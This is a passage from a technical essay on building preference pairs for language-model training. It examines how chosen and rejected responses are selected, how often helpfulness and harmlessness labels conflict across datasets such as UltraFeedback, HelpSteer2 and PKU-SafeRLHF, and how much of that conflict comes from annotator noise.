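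Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the mean of the four attribute scores, and the chosen response changed in about half of all cases. The fault can't explain most of these changes, because it affected only 2,000 examples, about 3% of the dataset. The rest must come from ties for first place and from real differences between the two kinds of score. With four responses per prompt, two unrelated scores would give the same top response about a quarter of the time, so agreement in about half of cases is better than chance but low for two ratings from the same judge.

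Argilla then trained a model called Notus with Zephyr's recipe and changed only the preference data:

| Benchmark | Zephyr (overall score) | Notus (attribute mean) |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate against a baseline model) | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| ARC (science questions) | 62.03 | 64.59 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 12.74 | 15.16 |

Changing half of the chosen responses made surprisingly little difference. Tunstall and colleagues put the uncertainty on Zephyr's AlpacaEval score at about one point, so Notus's lead there could easily be noise. Perhaps most of the changed labels were for pairs of similar quality, or these benchmarks are not sensitive enough to detect the difference. Argilla left open which score would work better once the fault was fixed. Zhang and colleagues later found that relabelling by the mean score worked better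 than relabelling by the overall score.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI later pointed out that UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA, so neither model's score on that test is reliable. Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo* collection lists a later version of the pairs without those prompts.

Holistic labels from a language model also need a way to detect ties. For some of its synthetic data, the Nemotron-4 team asked a model to compare two responses twice, swapping their order the second time, and kept the pair only if the same response won both times. They later replaced this judge with their reward model. On RewardBench's hardest chat comparisons, the reward model picked the better response 87% of the time and the judge 54%.

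### Which response becomes the rejected one?

When a prompt has more than two responses, the trainer also has to decide which one to reject, usually the worst, a random one, or the next best. Suppose a further response to the cleaning question, D, recommends mixing bleach with vinegar and scores 1 on both attributes. A has the highest mean score at 3.5, followed by B at 3.0 and D at 1.0. Rejecting the worst response gives the pair A over D, which has no conflict because A is better on both attributes. Rejecting the next best gives the conflicting pair, A over B. A random choice could give either pair.

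More generally, a wide enough gap in mean score rules out a conflict. Suppose two attributes are scored in whole numbers from 1 to 5. For their labels to conflict, a response can lead by at most four points on one attribute and must trail by at least one on the other, so the means differ by at most 1.5. Rejecting the worst response therefore tends to remove conflicts even without filtering, while rejecting the next best tends to keep them. But always rejecting the worst response makes many pairs easy, because the model only has to tell a good answer from a terrible one.

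Tunstall and colleagues picked the rejected response at random because they wanted more variety and a harder training task than best-against-worst pairs would give. Wang and colleagues used their goodness score to pair the best of ten responses with the worst. Neither team reports a comparison of the two methods, so it's hard to know how much the choice matters. Another version in the Hugging Face collection pairs the chosen response with every rejected one, which gives up to three pairs per prompt instead of one.

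The choice of rejected response also affects how many prompts remain after ties are removed. The documentation for distilabel, Argilla's tool for building such datasets, describes a "random" and a "worst" strategy. Both drop an example if the chosen and rejected responses have the same rating, unless the user asks to keep ties. For example, if four responses have ratings of 5, 5, 2 and 1, "worst" pairs a 5 with the 1 and keeps the prompt. "Random", the default, has a one-in-three chance of drawing the other 5 and dropping the prompt. Under either strategy, something other than the rating, such as the order in the file, has to determine which of the two top responses becomes the chosen one.

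### Margins and what the binary label leaves out

Dropping ties is the mildest form of a minimum margin, a rule that keeps a pair only if the scores differ by at least a set amount. A higher threshold makes sense when ratings are noisy. HelpSteer2's final filter allowed annotators of the same response to differ by up to two points on helpfulness, so a one-point lead for one response over another may not mean much. But a minimum margin on the mean also removes many conflicts, because leads in opposite directions cancel out. A threshold of 1 on the mean would drop A and B, although A leads by two points on helpfulness and B leads by one on harmlessness. A separate threshold of 2 on each attribute would keep A as the winner on helpfulness and drop the pair only from the harmlessness set.

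Once a pair passes the threshold, DPO does not use the size of the gap. Sun and colleagues describe the binary label as putting all the weight on one response and none on the other, which loses both the strength of a preference and the possibility that two responses are equally good. For A and B, the label "A" does not record that A won by only half a point on the mean, that it led by two points on helpfulness, that B was safer, or that a weight on helpfulness below one third would have reversed the result. A pair with scores of (5, 5) and (1, 1) gets the same kind of label.

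The Nemotron-4 team found this loss of information harmful in practice. Some of their rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, and DPO pushed the model away from them as hard as from terrible responses. Their alternative, reward-aware preference optimization, keeps the gap. Let $z$ be the DPO quantity from the first section, with the chosen response as $y_1$, and let $g$ be the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, multiplied by a constant $\eta$. The loss for a pair is

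$$\sigma(g)\log\frac{\sigma(g)}{\sigma(z)} + \big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(g)}{1-\sigma(z)}$$

This is zero when $z = g$ and grows as they move apart, so training moves the model toward a particular gap instead of the largest possible one. With $\eta = 1$ and the mean as the reward, $g$ is 0.5 for A and B. The model should then prefer A with a probability of about 62%, whereas DPO would keep pushing that probability toward 100%. The target also changes gradually with the weights. If the helpfulness weight falls from 0.35 to 0.3, the DPO label flips from A to B, but the target probability for A falls only from about 51% to 48%.

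In the Nemotron-4 experiments, the DPO stage lowered the MT-Bench score slightly, from 7.99 to 7.90, and one round of the new method then raised it to 8.21. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the share of prompts where the model followed every instruction rose from 61.7% to 78.2%. These results are encouraging, but the gains may not come from the new loss function alone, because the new method started from the DPO-trained model and used about 300,000 pairs, compared with 160,000 for DPO.

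A binary label can also build in a trade-off with an attribute that nobody rated. *Helpful or Safe?* tests this on 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback, which has no safety score. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the chosen-versus-rejected label on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained for safety on BeaverTails agreed on only 45.2%. The paper takes this as evidence that the labels encode a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. That seems right in that a model trained on them learns little about safety. But 45.2% is close to chance, so the labels seem closer to unrelated to safety than to favoring unsafe responses. Many UltraFeedback prompts also carry no risk, and a safety scorer's preference between two harmless answers may not mean much.

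### Is a longer answer a better one?

The rules so far all assume that a higher score is better, which is doubtful for verbosity. In the original HelpSteer guidelines from Wang and colleagues, a low-verbosity response gets straight to the point. The HelpSteer2 guidelines put 0 at "succinct", 2 at average length and 4 at "verbose". Annotators judge verbosity relative to what the user expects, so responses of equal length to different questions can get different ratings. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), which has a language model rate the same five attributes, warns the judge that complexity and verbosity are descriptive properties, not qualities to maximise.

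Verbosity roughly tracks length. Between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, the average response grew from 497 to 1,493 characters, and the average verbosity rating rose from 1.53 to 2.00. A plain mean of the five attributes therefore raises the scores of longer answers. In an example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a user asks for a yes or no on whether a paragraph about a pop song includes any religious comments. One response is just "No", and the other gives the same answer in a full sentence.

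| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Mean of five | Sum with 70B weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Full sentence | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 6.7 |

The sentence is chosen because its mean is higher, although under the guidelines "No" is more helpful and no worse on correctness or coherence. A perfect answer in the fewest and simplest words averages at most 2.4, while a mediocre answer that scores 2 on the three quality attributes and 4 on complexity and verbosity averages 2.8. The problem would probably be worst among pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Correctness and coherence rarely differ within such pairs, so complexity and verbosity would often decide which response is chosen, and adding these pairs would mostly teach the model to write longer and more elaborate answers.

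Nvidia soon stopped asking for maximum verbosity when generating responses. For HelpSteer2, whose responses were much longer, Wang and colleagues found that a middle setting of 2 for both verbosity and complexity worked better. The goodness score leaves out verbosity. The full reward gives verbosity a negative weight and complexity a positive one, so a response that is one point higher on both still gains 0.15 with the 70B weights. The penalty therefore mainly lowers the scores of answers that are longer but not more complex.

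No fixed weight can express "about average length is best", because a positive weight always favours the longest answer and a negative one the shortest. A trainer could score the distance from 2 instead, but that would mark down the one-word "No", which was the better answer. A negative weight made sense at least for the chat models of 2024. In a human evaluation in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, annotators judged 20.1% of the new model's responses too long and 0.5% too short, compared with 25.7% and 0.3% for GPT-4.

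Leaving verbosity out of the sum may be enough when length has little influence on the other ratings. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, the average response was 1,514 characters long before DPO, 1,532 after training on the helpfulness pairs and 1,492 after training on the goodness pairs. The correlation between length and helpfulness was only 0.08 in that dataset, compared with 0.20 in the original HelpSteer. A judge that favours long answers could push it higher, and length would then affect the labels through the helpfulness score even with verbosity left out.

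## How often do the labels disagree?

Published conflict rates range from about 4% to 80%, and rates for closely related data can differ by a factor of more than ten. Researchers counted different things, so each rate should be reported with its definition and the rate expected if labels were assigned by coin flip.

The most direct way to measure disagreement is to count how often the labels differ in pairs labeled on every attribute. Li and colleagues did this with human labels and found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in 53.83% of pairs in BeaverTails. They used the PKU-SafeRLHF-10K release, so the figure covers about 10,000 pairs, far fewer than the larger BeaverTails release. In HelpSteer, they found conflicts in 11.86% of pairs with three attributes, 15.89% with four, and 17.94% with five.

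Other researchers used a different definition, different labels or both. Zhang and colleagues compared UltraFeedback's attribute scores with its holistic score and found conflicts in nearly 30% of samples. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, an earlier version of their 2026 paper, report that in 40% of HelpSteer2 pairs the winning response is no better than the losing one on harmlessness. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, had GPT-4o judge pairs separately on each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, with "no preference" allowed as an answer. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses.

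*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) tests a way of choosing between a helpful model's answer and a cautious model's answer. To select the hardest cases from PKU-SafeRLHF, it kept only pairs in which the more helpful response was not the safer one and the two responses had different severity levels. That left 3,552 of roughly 90,000 pairs, or about 4%. Vu and colleagues used reward models to label responses that their own models had just generated.

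The table also includes rates from earlier sections. The last column gives the rate for unrelated labels with no ties.

| Source | Data | What counts as a conflict | Judge | Rate | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | Helpfulness and harmlessness labels differ | People | 53.83% | 50% |
| Li and colleagues | HelpSteer; 3, 4 and 5 attributes | Any two labels differ | People | 11.86%, 15.89%, 17.94% | 75%, 87.5%, 94% |
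| Tsoi and Dönmez | HelpSteer, untied pairs | Helpfulness and verbosity labels differ | People | 23% if longer is better, 77% if shorter is | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | UltraFeedback | An attribute contradicts the holistic label | GPT-4 | Nearly 30% | 50% or more |
| *Helpful or Safe?* | UltraFeedback, 500 pairs | Safety scorer prefers the rejected response | Reward model | 54.8% | 50% |
| Xu and colleagues | HelpSteer2 | Winner does not score strictly higher on harmlessness | Reward model | 40% | 50% |
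| *Conformal Arbitrage* | PKU-SafeRLHF | More helpful response is not the safer one, and severity differs | People with GPT-4 | About 4% | Half the share of pairs whose severity differs |
| Buyl and colleagues | Test pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF | Any two of 21 principles disagree | GPT-4o | 15–20% | Almost 100% |
| Vu and colleagues | New responses, PKU-SafeRLHF attributes (2) | Any two scores point opposite ways | Reward models | 50–60% | 50% |
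| Vu and colleagues | New responses, UltraFeedback attributes (4) | Same | Reward models | 29–44% | 87.5% |
| Vu and colleagues | New responses, HelpSteer attributes (5) | Same | Reward models | 58–80% | 94% |
| *Which Preferences to Train On?* | New summaries | Two scorers order the pair differently | Reward models | About 56% | 50% |

### What would chance give?

Suppose each of $k$ attributes picks one of the two responses by a fair coin flip, with no ties. The first attribute can pick either response. Each of the other $k-1$ attributes then has a one-in-two chance of matching it, so all of them agree with probability $2^{1-k}$. The chance conflict rate is

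$$1 - 2^{1-k}$$

If the labels were independent and each response in a pair were equally likely to be preferred, at least two labels would disagree in 50% of pairs with two attributes, 75% with three, 87.5% with four and about 94% with five. A higher rate suggests that the attributes tend to favor different responses, and a much lower rate suggests that they tend to favor the same one.

In PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict on 53.83% of pairs, so the two attributes are only slightly opposed. When neither attribute has ties, the correlation between the labels is the agreement rate minus the conflict rate, here 46.17% − 53.83%, or about −0.08. The sampling error on 10,000 pairs is roughly half a percentage point, so the excess over 50% is probably real, but it is so small that knowing which response is more helpful barely helps predict which one is safer.

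Li and colleagues nevertheless interpret their figure as strong conflict between attributes, while *Which Preferences to Train On?* treats a rate of about 56% as barely any conflict. The second reading fits the numbers better. Unrelated attributes are still a nuisance in training, though, because half of the pairs have opposite labels.

A conflict rate near 50% can also be the average of two very different groups. If half the pairs in a dataset had an 80% conflict rate and the other half had a 28% rate, the overall rate would be 54%. Red-team data could easily look like this, with many conflicts where one response complies and the other refuses, and fewer where both responses are safe. Random labeling errors also push any two-attribute conflict rate toward 50%, and annotators in *Safe RLHF* agreed with each other on only 69% of helpfulness labels and 66.53% of safety labels.

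### What do ties do to the rate?

HelpSteer's conflict rates are far below chance, partly because of ties. Two responses often get the same whole-number score on an attribute, and a tied attribute can't conflict with any other. Li and colleagues don't explain how they counted ties in these rates.

The chance formula is easy to extend. Suppose each attribute ties with probability $t$ and otherwise favours either response equally often. A pair avoids conflict if every attribute favours A or ties, or if every attribute favours B or ties. Each of these has probability $((1+t)/2)^k$, and both include the case where everything ties, which has probability $t^k$. The conflict rate is then

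$$1 - 2\left(\frac{1+t}{2}\right)^k + t^k$$

In HelpSteer2, about 29% of pairs tie on helpfulness. Coherence probably ties more often, so the table also tries one half.

| Attributes | Chance, no ties | Chance, 29% ties | Chance, 50% ties | Measured in HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 49% | 28% | 11.86% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 66% | 43% | 15.89% |
| 5 | 94% | 78% | 56% | 17.94% |

If the attributes were unrelated, about 70% of the labels would have to be ties for the conflict rate with three attributes to be near 12%, and with that many ties the rate with five would be 28%. HelpSteer's attributes therefore seem to be positively correlated, as expected given how closely the other four track helpfulness.

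Ties also explain why two counts on this dataset seem to contradict each other. Tsoi and Dönmez found conflicts in 23% of pairs using only helpfulness and verbosity, while Li and colleagues found them in 17.94% using all five attributes. Adding attributes to a fixed set of pairs cannot lower the share with a conflict, so the two counts must cover different pairs. Tsoi and Dönmez left out pairs that tie on helpfulness or verbosity.

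Filtering can affect the conflict rate just as much. In their training experiments on correctness and verbosity, Li and colleagues dropped tied pairs and texts longer than 512 tokens (word pieces), because one of their models couldn't handle more. That left 970 training pairs from HelpSteer's 37,120 responses. HelpSteer's prompts often include a long reference text, so a conflict rate on the remaining pairs would mostly describe short tasks.

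The low rate from Buyl and colleagues probably depends on ties even more. With 21 unrelated principles and no ties, all but about one pair in a million would have a conflict. But most principles have nothing to do with most prompts, and GPT-4o could decline to choose. If it had no preference in 95% of its judgements, the formula gives a conflict rate of about 17% for unrelated principles. The 95% is only illustrative, as they did not report that figure, but it shows that the 15–20% they measured is compatible with principles that agree no more often than chance. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles would leave fewer pairs on which GPT-4o has no preference, but would probably produce more conflicts as well as more agreement.

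A strict inequality has the opposite effect. Under the strict test from Xu and colleagues, a pair that ties on helpfulness and differs on harmlessness counts as a conflict. Vu and colleagues would not count it as one, and Tsoi and Dönmez would drop the pair. The strict test has less effect on the 40% figure than this example suggests, because a reward model's decimal scores almost never tie.

### Why does PKU-SafeRLHF have several rates?

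The 53.83%, 50–60%, 15–20% and 4% in the first table all involve data or attributes from PKU-SafeRLHF. The 4% is the lowest because the filter in *Conformal Arbitrage* requires the two responses to differ in severity level. This removes the pair about breaking into a government database, whose labels conflict but whose responses are both rated "severe". The filter also removes every pair in which both responses are safe. The 4% is therefore closer to the share of pairs with the worst conflicts than to the overall rate of conflict.

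Ji and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels for the same pairs, so counting the disagreements in the full dataset would take only a few lines of code. The count would be useful because the 10,000 pairs behind the 53.83% figure may not represent the full dataset.

The 50–60% from Vu and colleagues is weak support for the 53.83% because their selection method favours conflicts. When choosing which labels to buy, they preferred those likely to change the model's current preference. Suppose their estimators put the probability that response A wins at 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. The model's own probability for A must differ from at least one of these estimates by 0.3 or more, so the pair keeps a high priority unless the method has already bought similar labels. A pair has no priority when the attributes agree with each other and with the model. They picked labels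 at random only in the first of their six rounds.

For UltraFeedback, this bias strengthens the result. Vu and colleagues used a method biased toward finding conflicts, yet found them in only 29–44% of pairs, whereas four unrelated attributes would conflict in 87.5%. The figure from Zhang and colleagues is also below chance, which would be 50% if each sample tests one attribute against the holistic label, or 94% if a contradiction from any of the four attributes is enough.

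### Which responses and prompts are in the data?

Even with a fixed definition, the conflict rate depends on the mix of responses. The four responses to the cleaning question are scored A (4, 3), B (2, 4), C (5, 5) and D (1, 1). They form six pairs, and only A–B conflicts, so the rate is 17%. Without D it is 33%, and with only A and B it is 100%. Adding a response that is best or worst on both attributes lowers the rate, even though the existing labels stay the same.

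This probably explains part of UltraFeedback's low rate. The four responses to each prompt came from different models, and a much stronger model tends to win on every attribute. Vu and colleagues compared responses from one model at one stage of training. Those responses were probably closer in quality, which makes attributes more likely to disagree.

The disagreement rate also depends on the prompts. Requests for help with a crime tend to make the labels disagree, while both responses to a request to summarise an article are usually safe. HelpSteer2 excludes unsafe content, so the 40% from Xu and colleagues mostly reflects a reward model choosing between two harmless answers. As with the 54.8% in *Helpful or Safe?*, such choices could be close to random, and 40% is not far from the 50% that random choices would give.

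### Can anyone measure conflict without shared pairs?

Counting disagreements requires two labels on the same pair, which HH-RLHF lacks. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, confirmed that the helpfulness and harmlessness subsets they used have no pairs with reversed labels and share only 0.86% of their prompts. But one can still train a model on one attribute and test it on another. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on each attribute in turn and measured the share of held-out pairs for which training had moved the model toward the chosen response ($z > 0$ in DPO terms). The untrained model scores 50% by definition.

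| Dataset | Trained on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | Honesty | 84.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction-following | 85.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 73.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 51.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 51.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 45.3% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 41.1% |
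| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 38.1% |

UltraFeedback's two attributes move together, which fits its low conflict rates. In HH-RLHF, training on either attribute made the model worse on the other. PKU-SafeRLHF shows no such opposition. Training on helpfulness even made the model favour safer responses, which is hard to reconcile with strongly opposed labels. But the Llama model had already been instruction-tuned, and a model that starts out cautious may respond differently from an untuned one, so these scores are only indirect evidence about the labels.

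Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, turned a similar idea into a single number, called Alignment Dimension Conflict. They train a reward model on the whole dataset and record its accuracy $u_s$ on each attribute $s$. Then they make one copy per attribute, train copy $i$ further on attribute $i$ alone, and record its new accuracy $\bar u_{i,s}$ on every other attribute. With $n$ attributes, the score is

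$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s\neq i}\min(\bar u_{i,s}-u_s,\ 0)^2$$

The score counts only losses in accuracy, and squaring gives large losses more weight. If extra training on helpfulness lowers accuracy on harmlessness by 10 points, and extra training on harmlessness lowers accuracy on helpfulness by 4 points, the score is (100 + 16) / 2 = 58.

HH-RLHF scored 85.04, UltraFeedback 67.23, and Wu and colleagues' own dataset, Hummer, 14.35. They built Hummer by having GPT-4 rate UltraFeedback pairs on six attributes and assigning each pair to the attribute with the largest rating margin. They print the datasets' scores as percentages, but these can't be shares of pairs. The square roots of the scores give typical accuracy losses of about 9, 8 and 4 points.

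The score also depends on how the reward model is trained. When Wu and colleagues drew more training pairs from the attributes on which the reward model lagged, Hummer's score fell from 14.35 to 11.04, with no change to the dataset. UltraFeedback's high score is surprising given its low conflict rates, although Bhandari and colleagues tested only two of its four attributes. Extra training on one attribute can make a reward model lose accuracy on another through forgetting, even if no pair has opposite labels. HH-RLHF, which has only one label per pair, got the highest score.

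## Is a disagreement a real trade-off or an annotation error?

Response B scored one point higher than response A on harmlessness. If the annotator stopped reading before the bleach warning at the end of response A, a more careful annotator might have scored the two equally, and the conflict would disappear. Other conflicts would remain however careful the annotator was, as with the user who wants to become a serial killer. Relabelling can fix an annotation error, but resolving a real trade-off requires someone to decide how much each attribute counts.

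### How often do two annotators agree?

The Peking University group reported inter-rater agreement, meaning how often two annotators give the same label to the same item (50% by guessing), for two rounds of labelling:

| Round | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Single overall label | Safety label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | 69.00% | 66.53% | 61.65% | not reported |
| *BeaverTails* | 62.39% | 60.91% | not reported | 81.68% |

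*Safe RLHF* gives the 66.53% as agreement on "safety". That figure is probably for the harmlessness ranking, because annotators in *BeaverTails* agreed far more often on the yes-or-no safety label than on either ranking.

Annotators agreed less often on the single label, which is mild evidence that trade-offs exist. If the more helpful response were usually also the safer one, picking the better response overall should be no harder than picking the more helpful one. But agreement differed about as much between the two rounds as between the two kinds of label. Annotators agreed on the separate labels in *BeaverTails* about as often as on the single label in *Safe RLHF*.

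Wang and colleagues measured agreement in HelpSteer2 with a weighted Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The weighting penalises a four-point difference much more than a one-point difference.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
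| Final dataset | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Some of the improvement came from clearer instructions. Wang and colleagues worked with Scale AI to clarify edge cases in the guidelines, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. The rest came from selection. They kept the three ratings that agreed best and removed annotators who often disagreed with others, which raises κ even if nobody rates more carefully. The last increase, from 0.706 to 0.791 for helpfulness, came entirely from dropping about 10% of the samples.

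A conflict involving coherence or complexity is therefore more likely to be noise than one involving correctness. But the coherence labels may be more reliable than their κ indicates, because almost every response scored near the top, and κ tends to be low when scores barely vary.

### How many conflicts could errors alone produce?

None of these papers estimates how many conflicts come from annotation errors. The calculation below is a new one, and it rests on strong assumptions. Suppose every pair has a right answer on each attribute, and an annotator gets it wrong with probability $e$, whichever response is better and whatever anyone else answers. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is $a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$. Solving for the error rate gives

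$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The *Safe RLHF* figures give an error rate of about 0.19 for helpfulness and 0.21 for harmlessness.

Now suppose the more helpful response is always also the safer one. The two labels would still conflict whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

$$s = 0.19 \times 0.79 + 0.21 \times 0.81 \approx 0.32$$

So about 32% of pairs would have conflicting labels without a single real trade-off in the data.

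The observed rate in PKU-SafeRLHF-10K is 53.83%. If a share $t$ of pairs truly conflicts, the observed rate is $t(1-s) + (1-t)s$, and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{0.5383 - s}{1-2s} \approx 0.61$$

Removing errors raises the conflict rate because random errors pull any rate toward 50%, so the true rate must be further from 50% than the observed one. Errors of this kind therefore can't explain a rate above 50% on their own. There must be some real opposition between the attributes, although 61% is still only a moderate tendency.

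By this calculation, about a quarter of the pairs with conflicting labels would have no real conflict, and about 43% of the pairs with matching labels would have a hidden one. A filter that removes pairs with conflicting labels would miss all of these hidden conflicts.

### Where does the calculation break down?

Error rates estimated from agreement between single annotators are too high if several people check each label. The larger BeaverTails release averages 3.34 annotations per response. If the final label were a majority vote of three, the error rates would fall to about 0.10 and 0.12, and the estimate of true conflict would fall from 61% to 56%. The original error rates are more realistic for the 30,000-response release, which has only one annotator per response.

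The 53.83% also comes from one release and the agreement figures from another set of labels. With the lower agreement from *BeaverTails*, errors alone would produce conflicts in 38% of pairs, and the estimate of true conflict would rise to 66%. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, where GPT-4 assisted, agreement between groups of checkers ranged from 82% to 88%. That would put the estimate at about 55%, but people who see the same GPT-4 suggestions may share its mistakes.

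Some pairs are much harder to label than others. Suppose annotators label clear pairs perfectly and flip a coin on the rest. Errors still produce conflicts in about a third of pairs if the same pairs are hard on both attributes, and in 44% if different pairs are hard on each.

The halo effect is probably the most serious problem. Annotators who like one thing about a response tend to rate its other qualities higher too, so their labels on two attributes agree more often than they should. HelpSteer2 shows signs of this, with a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness scores. If the final scores average three ratings, an inter-annotator κ of 0.79 would limit that correlation to about 0.92 when annotators' mistakes on the two attributes are unrelated, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The actual correlation is higher, so at least some mistakes must carry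 over from one attribute to the other.

A halo creates false agreement and hides real conflicts, so the observed conflict rate is too low. If a small halo lowers the chance that a truly agreeing pair gets conflicting labels by five points, and raises the chance that a truly conflicting pair gets matching labels by five points, the estimate of true conflict rises from 61% to 75%. The Peking University annotators could also see the safety labels when they ranked helpfulness, which made a halo more likely. It could explain why they rated the lawyer's-advice response to the bribery question as more helpful than the response that explained how to do it.

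Some shared mistakes don't change whether the labels conflict. If an annotator mixes up the two responses, for example, both labels flip, so a conflict is still a conflict. If most errors were like this, the true conflict rate would be close to the observed 54%.

Together, these problems leave the estimate anywhere from roughly 54% to 75% or more. The estimate shows that errors could account for many of the individual conflicts, but it is too unreliable to give the true conflict rate.

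### Are the disagreements errors at all?

The calculation treats each disagreement between annotators as a mistake by one of them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that most disagreements are differences in taste. The paper studies individual ratings from HelpSteer2, including those that Nvidia had filtered out, and from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs. In MultiPref, two people with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers compare each pair, and each gives separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness (*ResponseRank*, 2025).

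Annotators preferred different responses in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by the cause of the disagreement. A disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
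| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The "errors" row covers responses with mistakes that are hard to spot or that people judge more or less harshly, so even this row doesn't mean that annotators were careless. The shares come from small samples, and the researchers who sorted the samples agreed only moderately (κ of about 0.59), so the exact percentages are only rough. But verbosity is so far ahead in both datasets that the overall pattern is probably right.

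The study looked at disagreement between people about which response is better, not at conflicts between attributes, but it changes how to interpret the error rate. If two annotators disagree about helpfulness because one prefers short answers and the other prefers detail, neither is wrong, and a majority vote records the more common preference. A conflict between helpfulness and verbosity may then depend on who rated the pair. More careful annotators wouldn't remove that conflict, but separate instructions on how length should affect helpfulness might.

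### How can researchers tell a trade-off from noise?

The simplest test is to have new annotators label the same pairs. A conflict should recur if it reflects a real trade-off, but usually not if it was a mistake. Under the noise model above, 59% of the pairs with conflicting labels would conflict again, and 47% of the pairs whose labels matched the first time would conflict the second time. If every conflict were a mistake, both figures would be 32%, and if there were no mistakes, they would be 100% and 0%.

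MultiPref is well suited to separating real trade-offs from annotation errors because it has four annotations per pair. It also allows a direct test for the halo effect. The test compares how often helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict when they come from the same annotator with how often they conflict when they come from different annotators. If the same-annotator rate is clearly lower, annotators' overall impressions are influencing their separate labels.

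Relabelling tests for noise only if the new annotators follow the same rules as the original ones. *CourtGuard* (2026) relabelled PKU-SafeRLHF under a stricter policy based on the hazard standards of MLCommons, an industry group. Most of the labels that changed were on borderline responses, which gave neutral factual information that could still help someone cause harm. *CourtGuard* concludes that the changes reflect systematic differences in policy, not random noise.

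**Score margins.** Annotation errors mostly reverse preferences between responses with close scores. If researchers count only pairs that meet a minimum margin on both attributes, raising that margin should therefore move the conflict rate away from 50%. The rate should rise if the attributes truly oppose each other and fall if they truly agree. In the cleaning question, a minimum margin of two points would keep A's lead on helpfulness but not B's lead on harmlessness, so the pair would no longer count as a conflict.

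The *BeaverTails* rankings have no margins, but crowdworkers also rated their certainty in each answer from 0 to 3. Recounting the conflicts among only the most certain answers would serve the same purpose as filtering by margin.

A wide margin from one person is not conclusive, however. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other. Margins from a reward model are even less reliable. *Diverging Preferences* tested whether small margins could identify the pairs that divide annotators. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Models that predict a range of opinions instead of one score reached 0.55 to 0.65, which is better but still not very good.

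Preference pairs can be sorted by whether their two responses have the same safety label. The harmlessness label is much more reliable when one response is labeled safe and the other unsafe. With 81.68% agreement, the noise model implies that an annotator gets a safety label wrong about 10% of the time. Both labels would have to be wrong to reverse the order, which happens only about 1% of the time.

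When both responses in a pair have the same safety label, annotators must decide which of two unsafe responses is worse or which of two safe ones is safer. Agreement on these pairs is probably below the 60.91% for all pairs, since that average includes the easier mixed pairs, where only one response is unsafe. If the conflict rate is well above 50% in mixed pairs and close to 50% in the others, the trade-off is real but limited to mixed pairs. The data needed to calculate these two rates is public, and they would be more informative than any overall conflict rate.

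*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a partial check. It used GPT-4o-mini to relabel 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs as safe or unsafe, taking the response that annotators had marked as safer as the chosen one. The results imply the following breakdown:

| GPT-4o-mini's judgement | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both responses unsafe | About 82% |
| Only the chosen response safe | 16.0% |
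| Both responses safe | About 2% |
| Only the rejected response safe | About 0.3% |

When GPT-4o-mini could separate the two responses, it disagreed with the human order in only about one pair in 50, so inverted labels like the paper's example seem to be rare. The 82% is more worrying because, if GPT-4o-mini is right, most harmlessness labels in this sample rank two unsafe responses, which is where annotators are least reliable. But GPT-4o-mini may be stricter than the original annotators, as in *CourtGuard*, so the true share could be much lower.

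### Does the conflict lie in the values or in the data?

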